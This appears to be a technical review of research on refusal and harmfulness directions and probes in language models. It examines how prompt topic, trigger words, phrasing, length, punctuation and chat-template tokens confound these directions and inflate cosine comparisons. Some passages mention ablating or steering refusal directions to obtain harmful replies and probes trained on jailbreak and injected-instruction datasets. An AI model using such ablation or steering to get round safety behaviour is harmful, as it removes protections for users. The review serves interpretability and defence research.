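In Llama 2, the average cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions was only about 0.1. For comparison, the activations of new prompts had an average cosine with the refusal direction of 0.57 when the model refused and −0.14 when it answered. The last two figures compare activations with a direction, so they are only a rough guide to interpreting the cosine between two directions.

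A bigger problem is that both directions come mainly from the same diagonal contrast, refused harmful prompts against answered harmless ones, taken at different token positions. A low cosine between them shows that the model represents this contrast differently at the two positions, but not which vector represents harmfulness and which represents refusal. To determine which is which, we have to rely on the clustering and the reply inversion task.

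The cosine between the two directions also depends heavily on the layer. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) extracted both directions from the same 300 harmful AdvBench prompts and 300 harmless prompts from UltraChat, a set of ordinary conversations. In Llama-3.1 8B, the directions were closely aligned around layer 12 and diverged most in the late layers, a difference that averaging over layers hides.

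The token position where the directions are extracted can matter even more. In GPT-OSS-20B, Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine of 0.16 between the harmfulness direction at the instruction token and the refusal direction at a later position. When both directions came from the instruction token, the cosine was 0.977 after rescaling the activations. Reblitz-Richardson calls this close to a tautology because the two contrasts overlap there. The cosine was 0.49 within the model's written reasoning, where the contrasts overlap less.

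Chua and colleagues came closer to a within-row comparison by using the model's replies. They averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of each reply, then subtracted the average for harmful replies from the average for refusals to the same prompts. Because the prompts are the same, their topic and harmfulness should largely cancel. To find the harmfulness direction, they compared harmful replies with replies to safe prompts. In the late layers, the refusal and harmfulness directions were nearly perpendicular, but each remained aligned with the corresponding direction from the prompt.

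This is better evidence for two separate directions, though the measurements are not independent. Chua and colleagues ablated the original refusal direction to obtain the harmful replies, so the new refusal vector depends on the old one. An apology also uses different words from a set of instructions, and the averages will reflect that difference.

In a model tested on English and several Indian languages, *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) also found a low cosine (at most 0.10) between harmfulness and the change in activations that accompanies refusal. But in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) withdrew a claim based on a cosine of about 0.1 from XSTest prompts because the refusal direction had partly captured alarming words in harmless questions that the model refused.

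### Labelling by what the model does

Most extractions still label prompts by content. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), for example, compares 450 AdvBench prompts with 450 from Alpaca. These labels are easy to produce and the same for every model, but they result in the diagonal contrast. The alternative is to run the model on each prompt and label the prompt by the reply.

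Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, did this for four reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they reply. They collected 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts from five benchmarks. For each prompt, they sampled five chains of thought and five replies to each chain, for up to 25 replies. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the four models studied, scored every reply from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance. A prompt counted as refused if at least 80% of its scores were below 0.2, and as answered if at least 80% were above 0.8. They discarded all other prompts.

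Both groups come from one pool, so they should differ less in topic and style than AdvBench and Alpaca do. Repeated sampling also avoids labelling a prompt by one lucky or unlucky reply. However, selecting prompts by outcome brings in whatever causes the outcome. Suppose a model refuses when severity plus alarming wording reaches 3. The pool has equal numbers of prompts with severity 2 or 3 and alarming wording 0 or 1, in every combination:

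| Severity | Alarming wording | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | answered |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | refused |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | refused |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | refused |

Refused prompts average 2.67 for severity and 0.67 for alarming wording, against 2 and 0 for the answered ones. Although the two properties are unrelated in the pool, refused prompts score 0.67 higher on both, so the contrast includes severity and alarming wording as well as refusal. In a real pool, the answered prompts are also likely to be milder or less alarmingly worded. Since the pool in this study includes borderline prompts as well as clearly harmful ones, the refused and answered prompts almost certainly still differ somewhat in harmfulness.

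The scoring rule adds another difference. A reply that isn't a refusal gets the average of its ratings for specificity and convincingness, so a prompt needs detailed, persuasive replies to count as answered. This favours subjects the model knows well. Evasive or heavily qualified replies tend to score between the cutoffs, which excludes most of the prompts that produce them. The cutoffs also exclude many prompts that the model refuses only some of the time. The resulting direction describes clear cases and may work less well on borderline ones.

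The selected prompts also vary by model. On held-out prompts, the refusal rate before any intervention ranged from 29.8% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to 93.4% for GPT-OSS-20B. If GPT-OSS-20B refused the roughly 1,460 training prompts at a similar rate, it answered fewer than 100 of them, and the 80% rule would leave even fewer. Directions from two models may therefore differ because different prompts passed the filter.

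Behavioural labels also depend on what counts as a refusal. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) counts a reply that says "I can't" and then provides the requested content as a refusal, but not one that silently changes the subject. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts an evasive reply with no real content as a refusal, and a disclaimer followed by the harmful content as compliance. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) labels refusal and harm separately, because a reply that doesn't refuse hasn't necessarily complied. A single label can also hide different kinds of refusal, such as those Joad and colleagues produced by steering with their 11 directions.

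Yamaguchi and colleagues also labelled individual chains of thought, keeping a chain only if all five of its replies were refusals or all five complied, so the same prompt can appear in both groups. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, for example, a request about identity theft led to refusals after three chains and full compliance after two. Topic and harmfulness would cancel if every prompt appeared equally often in both groups, but the filter doesn't require this. The chains also differ in wording. For the identity theft request, chains that opened by describing someone asking the question tended to end in refusal, while chains that opened with the model trying to work out how the crime is done mostly ended in compliance. A direction averaged over the tokens of these chains could capture that difference in phrasing as well as refusal.

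## Which surface features of prompts do probes and directions pick up?

Topic, trigger words, phrasing and length can help separate harmful requests from everyday instructions. Most of the measurements were made on probes, so they apply only roughly to difference-in-means directions.

### How much the text alone gives away

One can check a probe by training a second classifier on the text alone, for example on word counts. If this classifier predicts the label about as well as the probe trained on activations, the probe's accuracy is no evidence that it detects anything beyond the prompt's wording.

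Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, ran this check on probes for harmful requests. They paired one of seven harmful datasets, including AdvBench and HarmBench, with a harmless one such as Alpaca, and trained a support vector machine on the last token's activation at the last layer. On held-out prompts from the same two datasets, accuracy was above 98% in the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models. They also trained naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words or short runs of words, and these reached between 84% and 100% accuracy, mostly above 95%.

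So words alone are nearly enough to tell these datasets apart. This doesn't show what the probes use, since two classifiers can agree on every prompt for different reasons. Their first-layer results are more suggestive, because probes there still reached 94% to 98% even though the model has barely begun to combine words.

Text-only classifiers sometimes do much worse than probes. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found this for a classifier based on word statistics when the task was to recognise high-stakes conversations in new datasets. Text-only classifiers can also improve with more training text. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, a word-based classifier for toxic text reached an AUC of 0.836 with 500 labelled examples and 0.904 with about 5,000. (AUC is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so guessing gives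 0.5.) A probe benefits from what the model learned in pretraining, while a word-based classifier learns only from its training examples, so the probe may do better only because the model already groups "rifle" with "pistol" by topic.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) uses a stricter comparison for another kind of refusal, in which a model declines a factual question it can't answer. Kazei trains four text-only classifiers. One uses the words, and another uses simple features such as the number of characters and words, the year mentioned and the number of capitalised words. The other two add the question's subject and its expected difficulty. Kazei credits a probe only with its margin over the best of the four.

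In telling upcoming refusals from upcoming wrong answers, the probe beat the best text-only classifier by 7.4 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B, 16.3 in Gemma 2 2B and 2.2 in Llama 3.2 3B. The Llama difference is within the noise. For Qwen, always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 73.2% of the time, while the best text-only classifier reached 82.0% and the probe 89.4%. A classifier using only the question's text therefore achieved more than half of the probe's improvement over that baseline. When Gemini 3.1 Pro regraded the answers, the Qwen probe's lead over the word classifier fell by about half, to 3.9 points.

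### Datasets the probe has not seen

Wang and colleagues trained probes on Alpaca and one of two harmful datasets, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and tested them on other datasets. Across seven models, the probes classified between 0.4% and 43.4% of AdvBench prompts as harmful, and between 0% and 30.5% of HarmBench prompts. But they correctly classified 79% to 95% of the prompts in Dolly, a set of harmless instructions.

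So the probes labelled most unfamiliar prompts harmless, whatever the prompts asked for. One possible reason is sentence form. The two harmful training sets consist mostly of questions, while Alpaca, AdvBench and HarmBench consist mostly of commands. A probe that had learned to tell questions from commands would group AdvBench with Alpaca. This can't be the whole explanation, because Dolly contains many questions and the probes still labelled most of it harmless.

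A badly placed cutoff may explain part of the collapse. Wang and colleagues report accuracy, which can fall either because a probe ranks prompts poorly or because its cutoff is in the wrong place. If every score on a new dataset shifts downwards, accuracy at the old cutoff falls even when harmful prompts still score above harmless ones. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest in four base models (models with no chat training) and tested them on another benchmark, OR-Bench. A cutoff that caught 90% of the harmful XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts. The probes still ranked toxic prompts above harmless ones better than chance, with AUCs of 0.669 to 0.840.

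More varied training data also helps. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined 18 datasets of harmful requests, jailbreaks, hidden instructions in emails and tool outputs, and ordinary text. A probe on Llama-3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets, and 0.912 when Fomin held out each dataset in turn. The probe detected 90.8% of AdvBench prompts without having trained on AdvBench, but it apparently needed similar data in training. Holding out AdvBench and HarmBench together reduced the share of their prompts that it detected from 71.1% to 44.6%.

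Activations also make it easy to tell which dataset a prompt came from. A separate classifier identified the source with 86% to 89% accuracy, depending on the layer. It reached 96.6% on the features of a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many features, only a few of them active at once. Most of the datasets contained only harmful or only harmless prompts, so knowing the source is usually enough to predict the label.

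Fomin tested whether the probes relied on dataset shortcuts and found little evidence that they did. Removing 14 features that looked like such shortcuts changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, so Fomin doesn't attribute the gap to them. Removing the 16 directions that best identified the dataset lowered accuracy on held-out datasets by 1.75 points, compared with 0.02 for random directions. Information about a prompt's source and information about its harmfulness seem to overlap, which would make it hard to remove one and keep the other.

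### Topic

OR-Bench allows a fairly direct test of whether probes pick up topic, because its toxic and safe prompts both deal with sensitive subjects. It contains 655 toxic prompts and 1,319 that sound harmful but that the benchmark's moderation step judged safe. When Tsatsos compared the toxic prompts with Alpaca instructions, every probe had an AUC between 0.944 and 0.998. The AUCs fell to between 0.669 and 0.840 when the safe OR-Bench prompts replaced the Alpaca instructions.

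Only the harmless prompts changed between the two comparisons, so much of the near-perfect separation from Alpaca must come from the harmful prompts' sensitive subjects or alarming tone. Errors in OR-Bench's labels could explain some of the drop, but they would have to be very common to explain all of it. The standard method for extracting a refusal direction takes its harmless prompts from Alpaca, so it uses the easier of the two comparisons.

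Kazei examined topic in a difference-in-means vector that contrasts refusals with wrong answers. In Qwen3-1.7B, this vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.46 with the direction of a probe trained on the same distinction. Kazei then passed each through the part of the model that turns activations into next-token scores. Both favoured "as", which begins the model's usual refusal, "As of my knowledge cutoff", but the difference-in-means vector also favoured "current", "currently" and "present".

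The model refused only questions about events after its training data ended. Kazei concludes that the difference-in-means vector picked up topical and time-related content, as the additive model would predict. But the time-related words could also be part of the refusal, which is partly about what the model currently knows. When Kazei used only questions about recent events, these words became more prominent. If they had come from a difference in topic, they should have faded, because both groups were now about recent events. The refused questions may still have concerned more recent events than the others, so the source of these words remains uncertain.

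### Trigger words

Words such as "kill" and "bomb" are common in harmful prompts and rare in Alpaca. XSTest has both harmless questions that use such words and harmful counterparts, for example how to kill a Python process and how to kill a person.

The probes in *False Sense of Security* wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless XSTest prompts, which shows that they depend strongly on alarming vocabulary or on something that accompanies it. This is to be expected, because nothing in the training data penalised a probe for treating "kill" as a sign of harm.

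Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest itself, so the alarming words appeared in both classes. Each probe's test prompts were of a type it hadn't seen in training, such as figurative language or historical events. The probes reached AUCs of 0.878 to 0.931, while the best text-only classifier, which used short sequences of characters, reached 0.728. Activations therefore contain information that distinguishes harmful from harmless uses of the same words, and a probe can learn to use it when the training data require it.

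This training didn't make the probes reliable elsewhere. At their default cutoff, they flagged 29% to 42% of the safe but alarming OR-Bench prompts, compared with at most 3% of Alpaca instructions. On OR-Bench, the probe on Llama-3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.669, barely better than the 0.640 of the text-only classifier, which uses character sequences. Tsatsos didn't measure whether any model refused, so the results concern harmfulness as the benchmarks define it.

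Trigger words seem to matter less for harmful prompts. Kwon compared AdvBench prompts with and without trigger words and found a refusal rate of 100% and a harm-probe score of about 0.98 in both groups.

### Phrasing

To test whether probes respond to the form of a request, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of each prompt and keep its grammar and length. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They gave these cleaned prompts to probes that had trained on the original harmful dataset and a harmless one. They then had GPT-4o paraphrase the cleaned prompts with different sentence structures, and tested the probes again. For probes that had trained with Alpaca, the share of these harmless prompts that they correctly labelled harmless was:

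| Model | AdvBench, cleaned | AdvBench, paraphrased | HarmBench, cleaned | HarmBench, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | 24.4% | 82.7% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 20.6% | 96.0% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 26.4% | 99.8% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

Logistic regression and a small neural network did about as badly as the support vector machine on the cleaned prompts. Wang and colleagues conclude that probes mainly learn instructional patterns and trigger words instead of the meaning of harm.

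The results show that these probes depend heavily on something the cleaned prompts share with the originals, but not that the probes ignore harm. Every training prompt phrased like AdvBench was harmful, so the probes could not learn from that data to distinguish phrasing from harm.

Suppose a probe computes

$$s = 0.4\,H + 0.6\,F$$

where $H$ is 1 for harmful content and 0 otherwise, $F$ is 1 for AdvBench phrasing and 0 otherwise, and the probe labels a prompt harmful if $s$ is above 0.5. Its training accuracy is perfect, because the harmful prompts score 1 and the harmless ones 0. A cleaned prompt scores 0.6, so the probe wrongly flags it. A harmful request in unfamiliar phrasing scores 0.4, so the probe misses it. This probe would fail both of the tests that Wang and colleagues ran, yet 40% of its weight is on harm.

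The cleaned prompts are also strange. GPT-4o was told to use harmless words that sound or look like the originals, with "lauder clothes" as an example replacement for "launder money". The probed model might process such a phrase as a misspelling of the original. A probe that flags it makes a different kind of mistake from one that flags a normal question about laundry.

The recovery after paraphrasing is hard to interpret for two reasons. First, Wang and colleagues told GPT-4o to preserve length when cleaning prompts but not when paraphrasing them, so paraphrasing may have changed length as well as phrasing, and the experiment can't separate the two. Second, they paraphrased only the cleaned prompts. Without paraphrased harmful prompts for comparison, we can't tell whether the probes could again detect harmless content or would label almost anything in GPT-4o's wording harmless.

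A failed probe also doesn't show that the model lacks a concept of harm, as Wang and colleagues point out. When they asked the models directly whether each prompt was harmful, accuracy was between 96.5% and 100%. They infer that the models understand harm and the probes fail to use that understanding. That's probably right, but they asked about the original datasets, where counting words also separates harmful from harmless prompts well. Asking about the cleaned prompts would have been a better test. The XSTest results from Tsatsos are stronger evidence, because vocabulary in XSTest is a much weaker clue to whether a prompt is harmful.

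David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, partly answer *False Sense of Security*. They add a short instruction after the user's message and apply the probe at the end of it. One version tells the model to begin its reply by classifying the input as malicious or benign, another asks for the labels A or B without defining them, and others only state an irrelevant fact or ask the model to read carefully. They match the instructions in length and test on 13 benchmarks, holding each out of training in turn.

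On Llama-3.1 8B, asking for "malicious" or "benign" raised the average AUC on unseen datasets by 3.8 points, and asking for A or B raised it by 3.6. The irrelevant fact and the request to read carefully made almost no difference. The same two classification instructions raised AUC by 3.2 and 2.7 points on Gemma-4 12B, and by about one point or less on Qwen3.5 9B. Since A and B contain no attack vocabulary, trigger words in the instruction can't explain the improvement. Naming the real classes did help at a 1% false alarm rate, where the share of attacks that the Llama probe caught rose by 19.6 points with "malicious" and "benign" but fell by 8.4 with A and B.

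David and Fomin describe their benchmarks as controlled for confounds, but the controls cover only the length of the added instruction and the source of the test data. The harmful prompts can still differ from the shared pool of harmless ones in topic, phrasing and length. David and Fomin acknowledge that the added instruction is itself an instructional pattern, and they don't claim that the probe detects true harmfulness.

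In their most relevant test for refusal directions, they computed a difference-in-means vector with one source of harmful prompts left out, then used it to rank the left-out prompts against harmless ones. Without any added instruction, the AUC was 0.93 on Llama, 0.96 on Qwen and 0.74 on Gemma. In Gemma, vectors from different sources were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.18.

So difference-in-means can work on new datasets, at least when the training prompts come from several sources. The high AUCs could still partly reflect a topic or tone that most attack datasets share. In Gemma, adding any of the instructions, even the irrelevant fact, raised the AUC to about 0.93. The content of the instruction can't have mattered much there, so the increase more likely came from where the vector was read.

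### Length

No published study seems to have isolated the effect of prompt length on a refusal direction. The closest evidence comes from text-only baselines. On XSTest, Tsatsos found that prompt length in characters predicted harmfulness with an average AUC of 0.508, close to chance, so length can't explain much of the XSTest probes' good performance. But the AUC for individual groups of prompts ranged from 0.21 to 0.83, so length can strongly predict harmfulness, in either direction, in a less balanced collection.

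Tsatsos also computed a direction for length by contrasting prompts above and below the median length, but used it to check how far directions rotate when a model is trained further. The result therefore doesn't show how much of a harm direction is length. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) varied input length from 600 to 6,000 tokens, but it measured how well models' answers identified harmful sentences and didn't examine activations.

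A direct test would vary length and harm independently. Researchers could take a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and make a long version of each by adding neutral text that doesn't change the request. This gives four average activations: $H_S$ and $H_L$ for short and long harmful prompts, and $N_S$ and $N_L$ for short and long harmless ones. They would then extract two directions, one in which the harmful prompts are longer and one in which they are shorter:

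$$r_+ = H_L - N_S, \qquad r_- = H_S - N_L$$

Half the sum of these vectors is the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts of the same length. Half their difference is the average effect of length:

$$\frac{r_+ + r_-}{2} = \frac{(H_L - N_L) + (H_S - N_S)}{2}, \qquad \frac{r_+ - r_-}{2} = \frac{(H_L - H_S) + (N_L - N_S)}{2}$$

If length has no effect, $r_+$ and $r_-$ will differ only by noise. Researchers can estimate that noise by extracting the same direction from random halves of the data. If harm shifts the average activation by 2 units and length shifts it by 1 unit in a perpendicular direction, the cosine between $r_+$ and $r_-$ will be $(4-1)/(4+1) = 0.6$. Ablating and adding each vector would show whether the length component changes how often the model refuses.

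The added text has its own topic and style, so the test should use several kinds of text and add the same ones to harmful and harmless prompts. The text should sometimes come before the request and sometimes after it, because text after the request also moves the request further from the tokens where researchers measure the direction. The amount of text should match the real difference in length between datasets such as AdvBench and Alpaca, because a much larger difference could produce a strong length component that ordinary refusal directions don't have.

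## How do the chat template and the token position affect the result?

A refusal direction depends on where in the prompt researchers measure the activations. Most researchers use the post-instruction tokens because the model is about to reply at that point. *COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino et al., 2025) also supports this choice on the grounds that activations there carry less of the request's content.

It also helps that the measured token is the same for every prompt, because an activation contains information about its own token as well as about the text before it. Suppose that token $v$ adds a vector $e_v$ to the activation at its own position. The difference-in-means vector then includes the term

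$$\sum_v \left(p_{\text{harmful}}(v) - p_{\text{harmless}}(v)\right) e_v$$

where $p_{\text{harmful}}(v)$ and $p_{\text{harmless}}(v)$ are the shares of prompts in each set that have token $v$ at the measured position. At a template token, this term is zero. At the last token of the user's instruction, it is zero only if harmful and harmless prompts end in the same ways.

### A harm direction that tracked punctuation

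Harmful and harmless instructions end differently in standard datasets. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) drew 256 of each from the same collections that Arditi and colleagues used for training. Of the harmful instructions, 84% ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones. If all the instructions that didn't end in a word ended in a full stop, the term above would be $0.65\,(e_{\text{word}} - e_{\text{stop}})$, where $e_{\text{word}}$ is the average contribution of a final word.

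Chang and colleagues extracted a harm direction at the last instruction token in models from 75 separate training runs, each with about a billion parameters. They then projected test prompts onto it and calculated how much of the variation the final token explained. Their measure is

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\sum_v n_v(\bar s_v - \bar s)^2}{\sum_t (s(t) - \bar s)^2}$$

where $s(t)$ is the projection of prompt $t$, $\bar s$ is the average over all prompts, and $\bar s_v$ is the average over the $n_v$ prompts that end in token $v$. A value of 1 means that the final token completely determines the projection, and 0 means that the average is the same for every final token.

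For example, suppose a harmless and a harmful prompt that both end in a full stop score 1.0 and 1.2, and a second harmless and harmful prompt that both end in a particular word score 3.0 and 3.2. Harmfulness adds 0.2 to the score, and ending in the word instead of a full stop adds 2. The total sum of squares is 4.04, of which the ending explains 4, so $\eta^2$ for the ending is 0.99.

The real values were almost as extreme. In 71 of the 75 runs, $\eta^2$ was between 0.97 and 0.99, so the supposed harm direction almost entirely measured how the prompt ended. In the other four runs, it was between 0.03 and 0.05, and Chang and colleagues don't know what the direction tracks there.

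The final token also inflated the agreement between models. When two models had the same training data but different random seeds, and $\eta^2$ was high in both, their projections correlated at 0.99. The correlation fell to 0.74 once Chang and colleagues removed the average for each final token, so the first figure overstates how reliably training produces the same harm direction. They decided not to use the harm direction as a comparison for the refusal direction.

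The difference in punctuation between the two sets is the likely cause, though they didn't test this by changing the endings. The models are also small, and larger ones may behave differently. Still, the result is a reason to check other directions extracted at this position, including Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction. Their XSTest prompts are all questions, so the prompts may have clustered partly by their question marks. One could check this by adding the same punctuation mark to every prompt and extracting the direction again.

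Measuring at a template token reduces the problem but does not remove it. At the last template token, the instruction's final token still explained 19% to 57% of the variance in projections onto the refusal direction. Attention can carry information about the instruction's ending forward to the template tokens, and prompts with the same ending may also be alike in other ways.

### Few dimensions at the template token

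The disadvantage of template tokens is that activations there vary in only a few directions. Reblitz-Richardson measured this with the participation ratio, which is roughly the number of directions that share most of the variation:

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Each $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the activations along one of a set of perpendicular directions, chosen so that the activations' coordinates along different directions are uncorrelated. If there are four directions with a variance of 1 each, the participation ratio is $16/4 = 4$. If one has a variance of 97 and the others each have a variance of 1, the ratio is $10{,}000/9{,}412$, or about 1.06, because almost all the variation is along one direction.

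Reblitz-Richardson compared the decision token, a template token just before the reply, with content positions, the tokens of the request itself. The last column shows the cosine similarity that only 5% of unrelated directions exceed at the decision token:

| Model | Decision token | Content positions | 95th percentile of chance cosines |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | 14.7 | above 40 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.6 | above 33 | 0.42 |
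| Llama-3.1 8B | 10.2 | above 35 | 0.51 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.8 | not measured | not given |

The GPT-OSS figure is 9.4 without rescaling the activations. The figures for content tokens also depend on the sample and on how the tokens are combined. In a later sample of 240 texts, Llama's participation ratio was 97.3 at the last content token but only 26.7 for activations averaged over all content tokens. The ratio at the decision token barely changed, at 10.3.

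A small sample can make a space look narrow, because 240 activations can vary in at most 239 directions. To check for this, Reblitz-Richardson shuffled each activation coordinate independently across texts, which keeps each coordinate's variance but destroys the correlations between coordinates. The real participation ratios were 4% to 8% of the shuffled ones, so sample size can't explain the narrowness.

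Some of the difference between positions is expected. At content positions, the token itself changes from text to text, which adds variation unrelated to refusal. The decision token is the same for every request, so only the information that attention brings from the request can vary there. Using a fixed token removes the punctuation problem, but it probably also helps make the space narrow.

### Chance cosines

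Unrelated directions can look similar when they are confined to a narrow part of the activation space. If all directions are equally likely, the cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. Activations in OLMo-3 7B have 4,096 dimensions, so the standard deviation would be $1/64$, or about 0.016, and only about one pair in 20 would have a cosine more than 0.03 from zero.

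Activations don't vary equally in all directions, so a fairer comparison draws random vectors $a$ and $b$ with the same variances $\lambda_i$ as the activations. The average of $(a^{\top}b)^2$ is then $\sum_i \lambda_i^2$, and the average of $\|a\|^2\|b\|^2$ is $(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2$. Dividing one by the other gives an approximate typical squared cosine:

$$\cos^2(a,b) \approx \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2} = \frac{1}{PR}$$

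For OLMo's decision token, the typical chance cosine is therefore about $1/\sqrt{14.7} = 0.26$, nearly 17 times the value for the full space. A cosine of 0.3 would be 19 standard deviations from zero if all 4,096 dimensions varied equally, but at the decision token it is only slightly larger than a typical chance value.

The cosine similarity between two directions at this position therefore means little without a null distribution for the same model and token. This applies to refusal directions extracted from different prompt sets or different languages.

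Low cosines are also easy to overinterpret. Reblitz-Richardson compared the refusal direction with one for moral judgement, taken at the same token from cases where the model was about to approve or disapprove of something. The cosine was 0.10 in OLMo, 0.32 in Qwen and 0.08 in Llama. Reblitz-Richardson interprets the OLMo and Llama figures as active separation between the two decisions, but they show only that there is no detectable alignment. Two random directions in a 15-dimensional space have a cosine between −0.10 and 0.10 nearly 30% of the time.

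A related test measures how much of a direction lies inside the subspace spanned by several others. Reblitz-Richardson built a moral subspace from three directions, each extracted from a different dataset of moral content, and checked that the test worked in OLMo by projecting each direction onto the space spanned by the other two. At the decision token, the fraction of each direction's length inside that space was between 0.40 and 0.47, below the 95th percentile for random directions (0.557).

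A test that doesn't distinguish a known moral direction from a random one can't show that the refusal direction lacks moral content. The narrow space again explains why random directions score high. In that space, a typical random direction has about $\sqrt{3/14.7} = 0.45$ of its length in a three-dimensional subspace, compared with $\sqrt{3/4096} = 0.03$ in the full space.

The participation ratio alone doesn't determine whether the test works. In GPT-OSS-20B, the moral directions scored 0.53, just above 0.48, the 95th percentile for random directions, even though the participation ratio was similarly low. Running the test on a direction with a known answer is more reliable than applying a fixed cutoff to the ratio.

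Content positions can also inflate cosines, in this case because one of the thousands of numbers in an activation can hold much of the variance. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports that one such number held 59% of the variance in Qwen2.5 7B and 32% in Llama-3.1 8B. The 95th percentile of chance cosines was 0.995 in Qwen and 0.90 in Llama, against 0.26 in OLMo, where no single number dominates. Two moral directions from Qwen had a cosine of 0.90, which is below that model's 95th percentile and so isn't good evidence that they are nearly identical.

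Dividing each number by its standard deviation mostly fixes this. In the activations used for that test, it raised the participation ratio from 1.0 to 39 in Qwen and from 1.5 to 89 in Llama. Rescaling doesn't fix the narrowness of the decision token, though. In OLMo, the random directions still scored 0.52 in the subspace test after this step, above the moral directions' original range.

### Is refusal anchored in the template?

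Template tokens may also affect whether a model refuses. Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, propose that models rely too heavily on these tokens when deciding whether to refuse. On this hypothesis, information about the request collects at the template tokens, and the model bases its decision mostly on that information.

Leong and colleagues tested six models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. They paired each harmful request from JailbreakBench with a harmless one from Alpaca that had the same number of tokens, so length couldn't explain the results. Each layer has many attention heads, and each head weights the tokens in its own way. For each head, they added up the attention from the last template token to the template and, separately, to the instruction.

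On harmful prompts, the attention heads that changed most tended to shift their attention from the instruction towards the template. For example, one head in Llama-3 8B attended to the word "tea" in a harmless instruction but to the template word "assistant" after a harmful one. The attention pattern shows where the head draws information from, but not whether refusal depends on that information.

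Leong and colleagues tested this in a second experiment using patching, which replaces part of a model's computation on one prompt with the corresponding part from another. In a harmful prompt, they replaced the information the last token drew from earlier tokens with the corresponding information from the paired harmless prompt. They patched the template and the instruction separately, starting with the most influential attention heads. They then measured how far the last token's final-layer activation moved along a difference-in-means direction for compliance, as a share of the gap between the two prompts.

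Patching the template in a small number of heads moved the activation substantially. Patching the instruction had much less effect, and in most models the effect stayed much smaller even with many more heads patched. The information about the request must originally come from the instruction, so the last token most likely receives it indirectly, from earlier template tokens that have already summarised it.

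However, the compliance direction contrasts JailbreakBench with Alpaca, so it can include topic as well as willingness to answer, and patching the template could have changed both. The template also can't be the only part of the prompt that affects refusal, since the models Zhao and colleagues tested still refused most harmful requests without the post-instruction tokens.

A direction extracted at a template token can also be useful at other positions, but this has to be tested for each layer. Leong and colleagues extracted harm directions at the end of the template in Llama-3 8B and applied them to the first 50 tokens of replies. The directions from the middle layers still distinguished harmful replies from harmless ones fairly accurately.

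Reasoning models are a harder case because they write out their reasoning between the user's turn and the final answer. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) extracted one direction at the end of the instruction and another at the end of the reasoning. With the reasoning held fixed, steering with the first direction reversed at most 39% of refusals and steering with the second at most 43%, a much weaker effect than in standard chat models. These low figures don't show that the directions fail to represent refusal, because the unsteered model wrote the reasoning, and any argument for refusing in it would still influence the answer.

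### Comparing directions from different setups

Two directions may both be called refusal directions but come from different tokens. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) compares activations with a refusal direction at the last prompt token in Qwen3 8B but at the fifth-from-last token in Llama-3.1 8B. In Llama's template, that token closes the user's turn. An activation there can't include information computed at later template tokens, so the measurements may capture different stages of the decision whether to refuse in the two models.

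Siu and colleagues consider the last five positions in every model. This is safe only if the template has at least five tokens after the instruction. With a shorter template, the earliest positions would fall inside the instruction, and differences in how prompts end would affect the vector again.

System prompts, the developer's instructions placed before the conversation, also vary between studies. Siu and colleagues evaluated their models without one, while *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* extracts the direction with "You are a helpful assistant." Using the same system prompt for both prompt sets doesn't guarantee that its effect cancels. If it changes the average activation by $c_{\text{harmful}}$ on harmful prompts and by $c_{\text{harmless}}$ on harmless ones, the extracted vector changes by

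$$c_{\text{harmful}} - c_{\text{harmless}}$$

The system prompt has no effect on the direction only if it shifts the harmful and harmless averages equally. An instruction to be careful with dangerous requests could easily have a larger effect on harmful prompts. Neither paper reports how much the direction changes with the system prompt, so a difference between their directions could come partly from the choice of system prompt.

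Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of padding more directly in *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*. Padding tokens are filler that makes all the prompts in a batch equally long, so that a model can process them together. The software should mask these tokens so that the model ignores them, but mistakes are common. The researchers deliberately left the padding unmasked in ten chat models and added between 1 and 128 filler tokens before each prompt. They then averaged the cosine similarity between the padded and unpadded refusal directions across layers.

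The direction drifted much as the activations did. The drift was large in Qwen 1.8B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and both Llama-2 models, and small in the Gemma models. In most models, the harmful and harmless prompts remained almost as well separated as before, so good separation doesn't show that the software handled the padding correctly.

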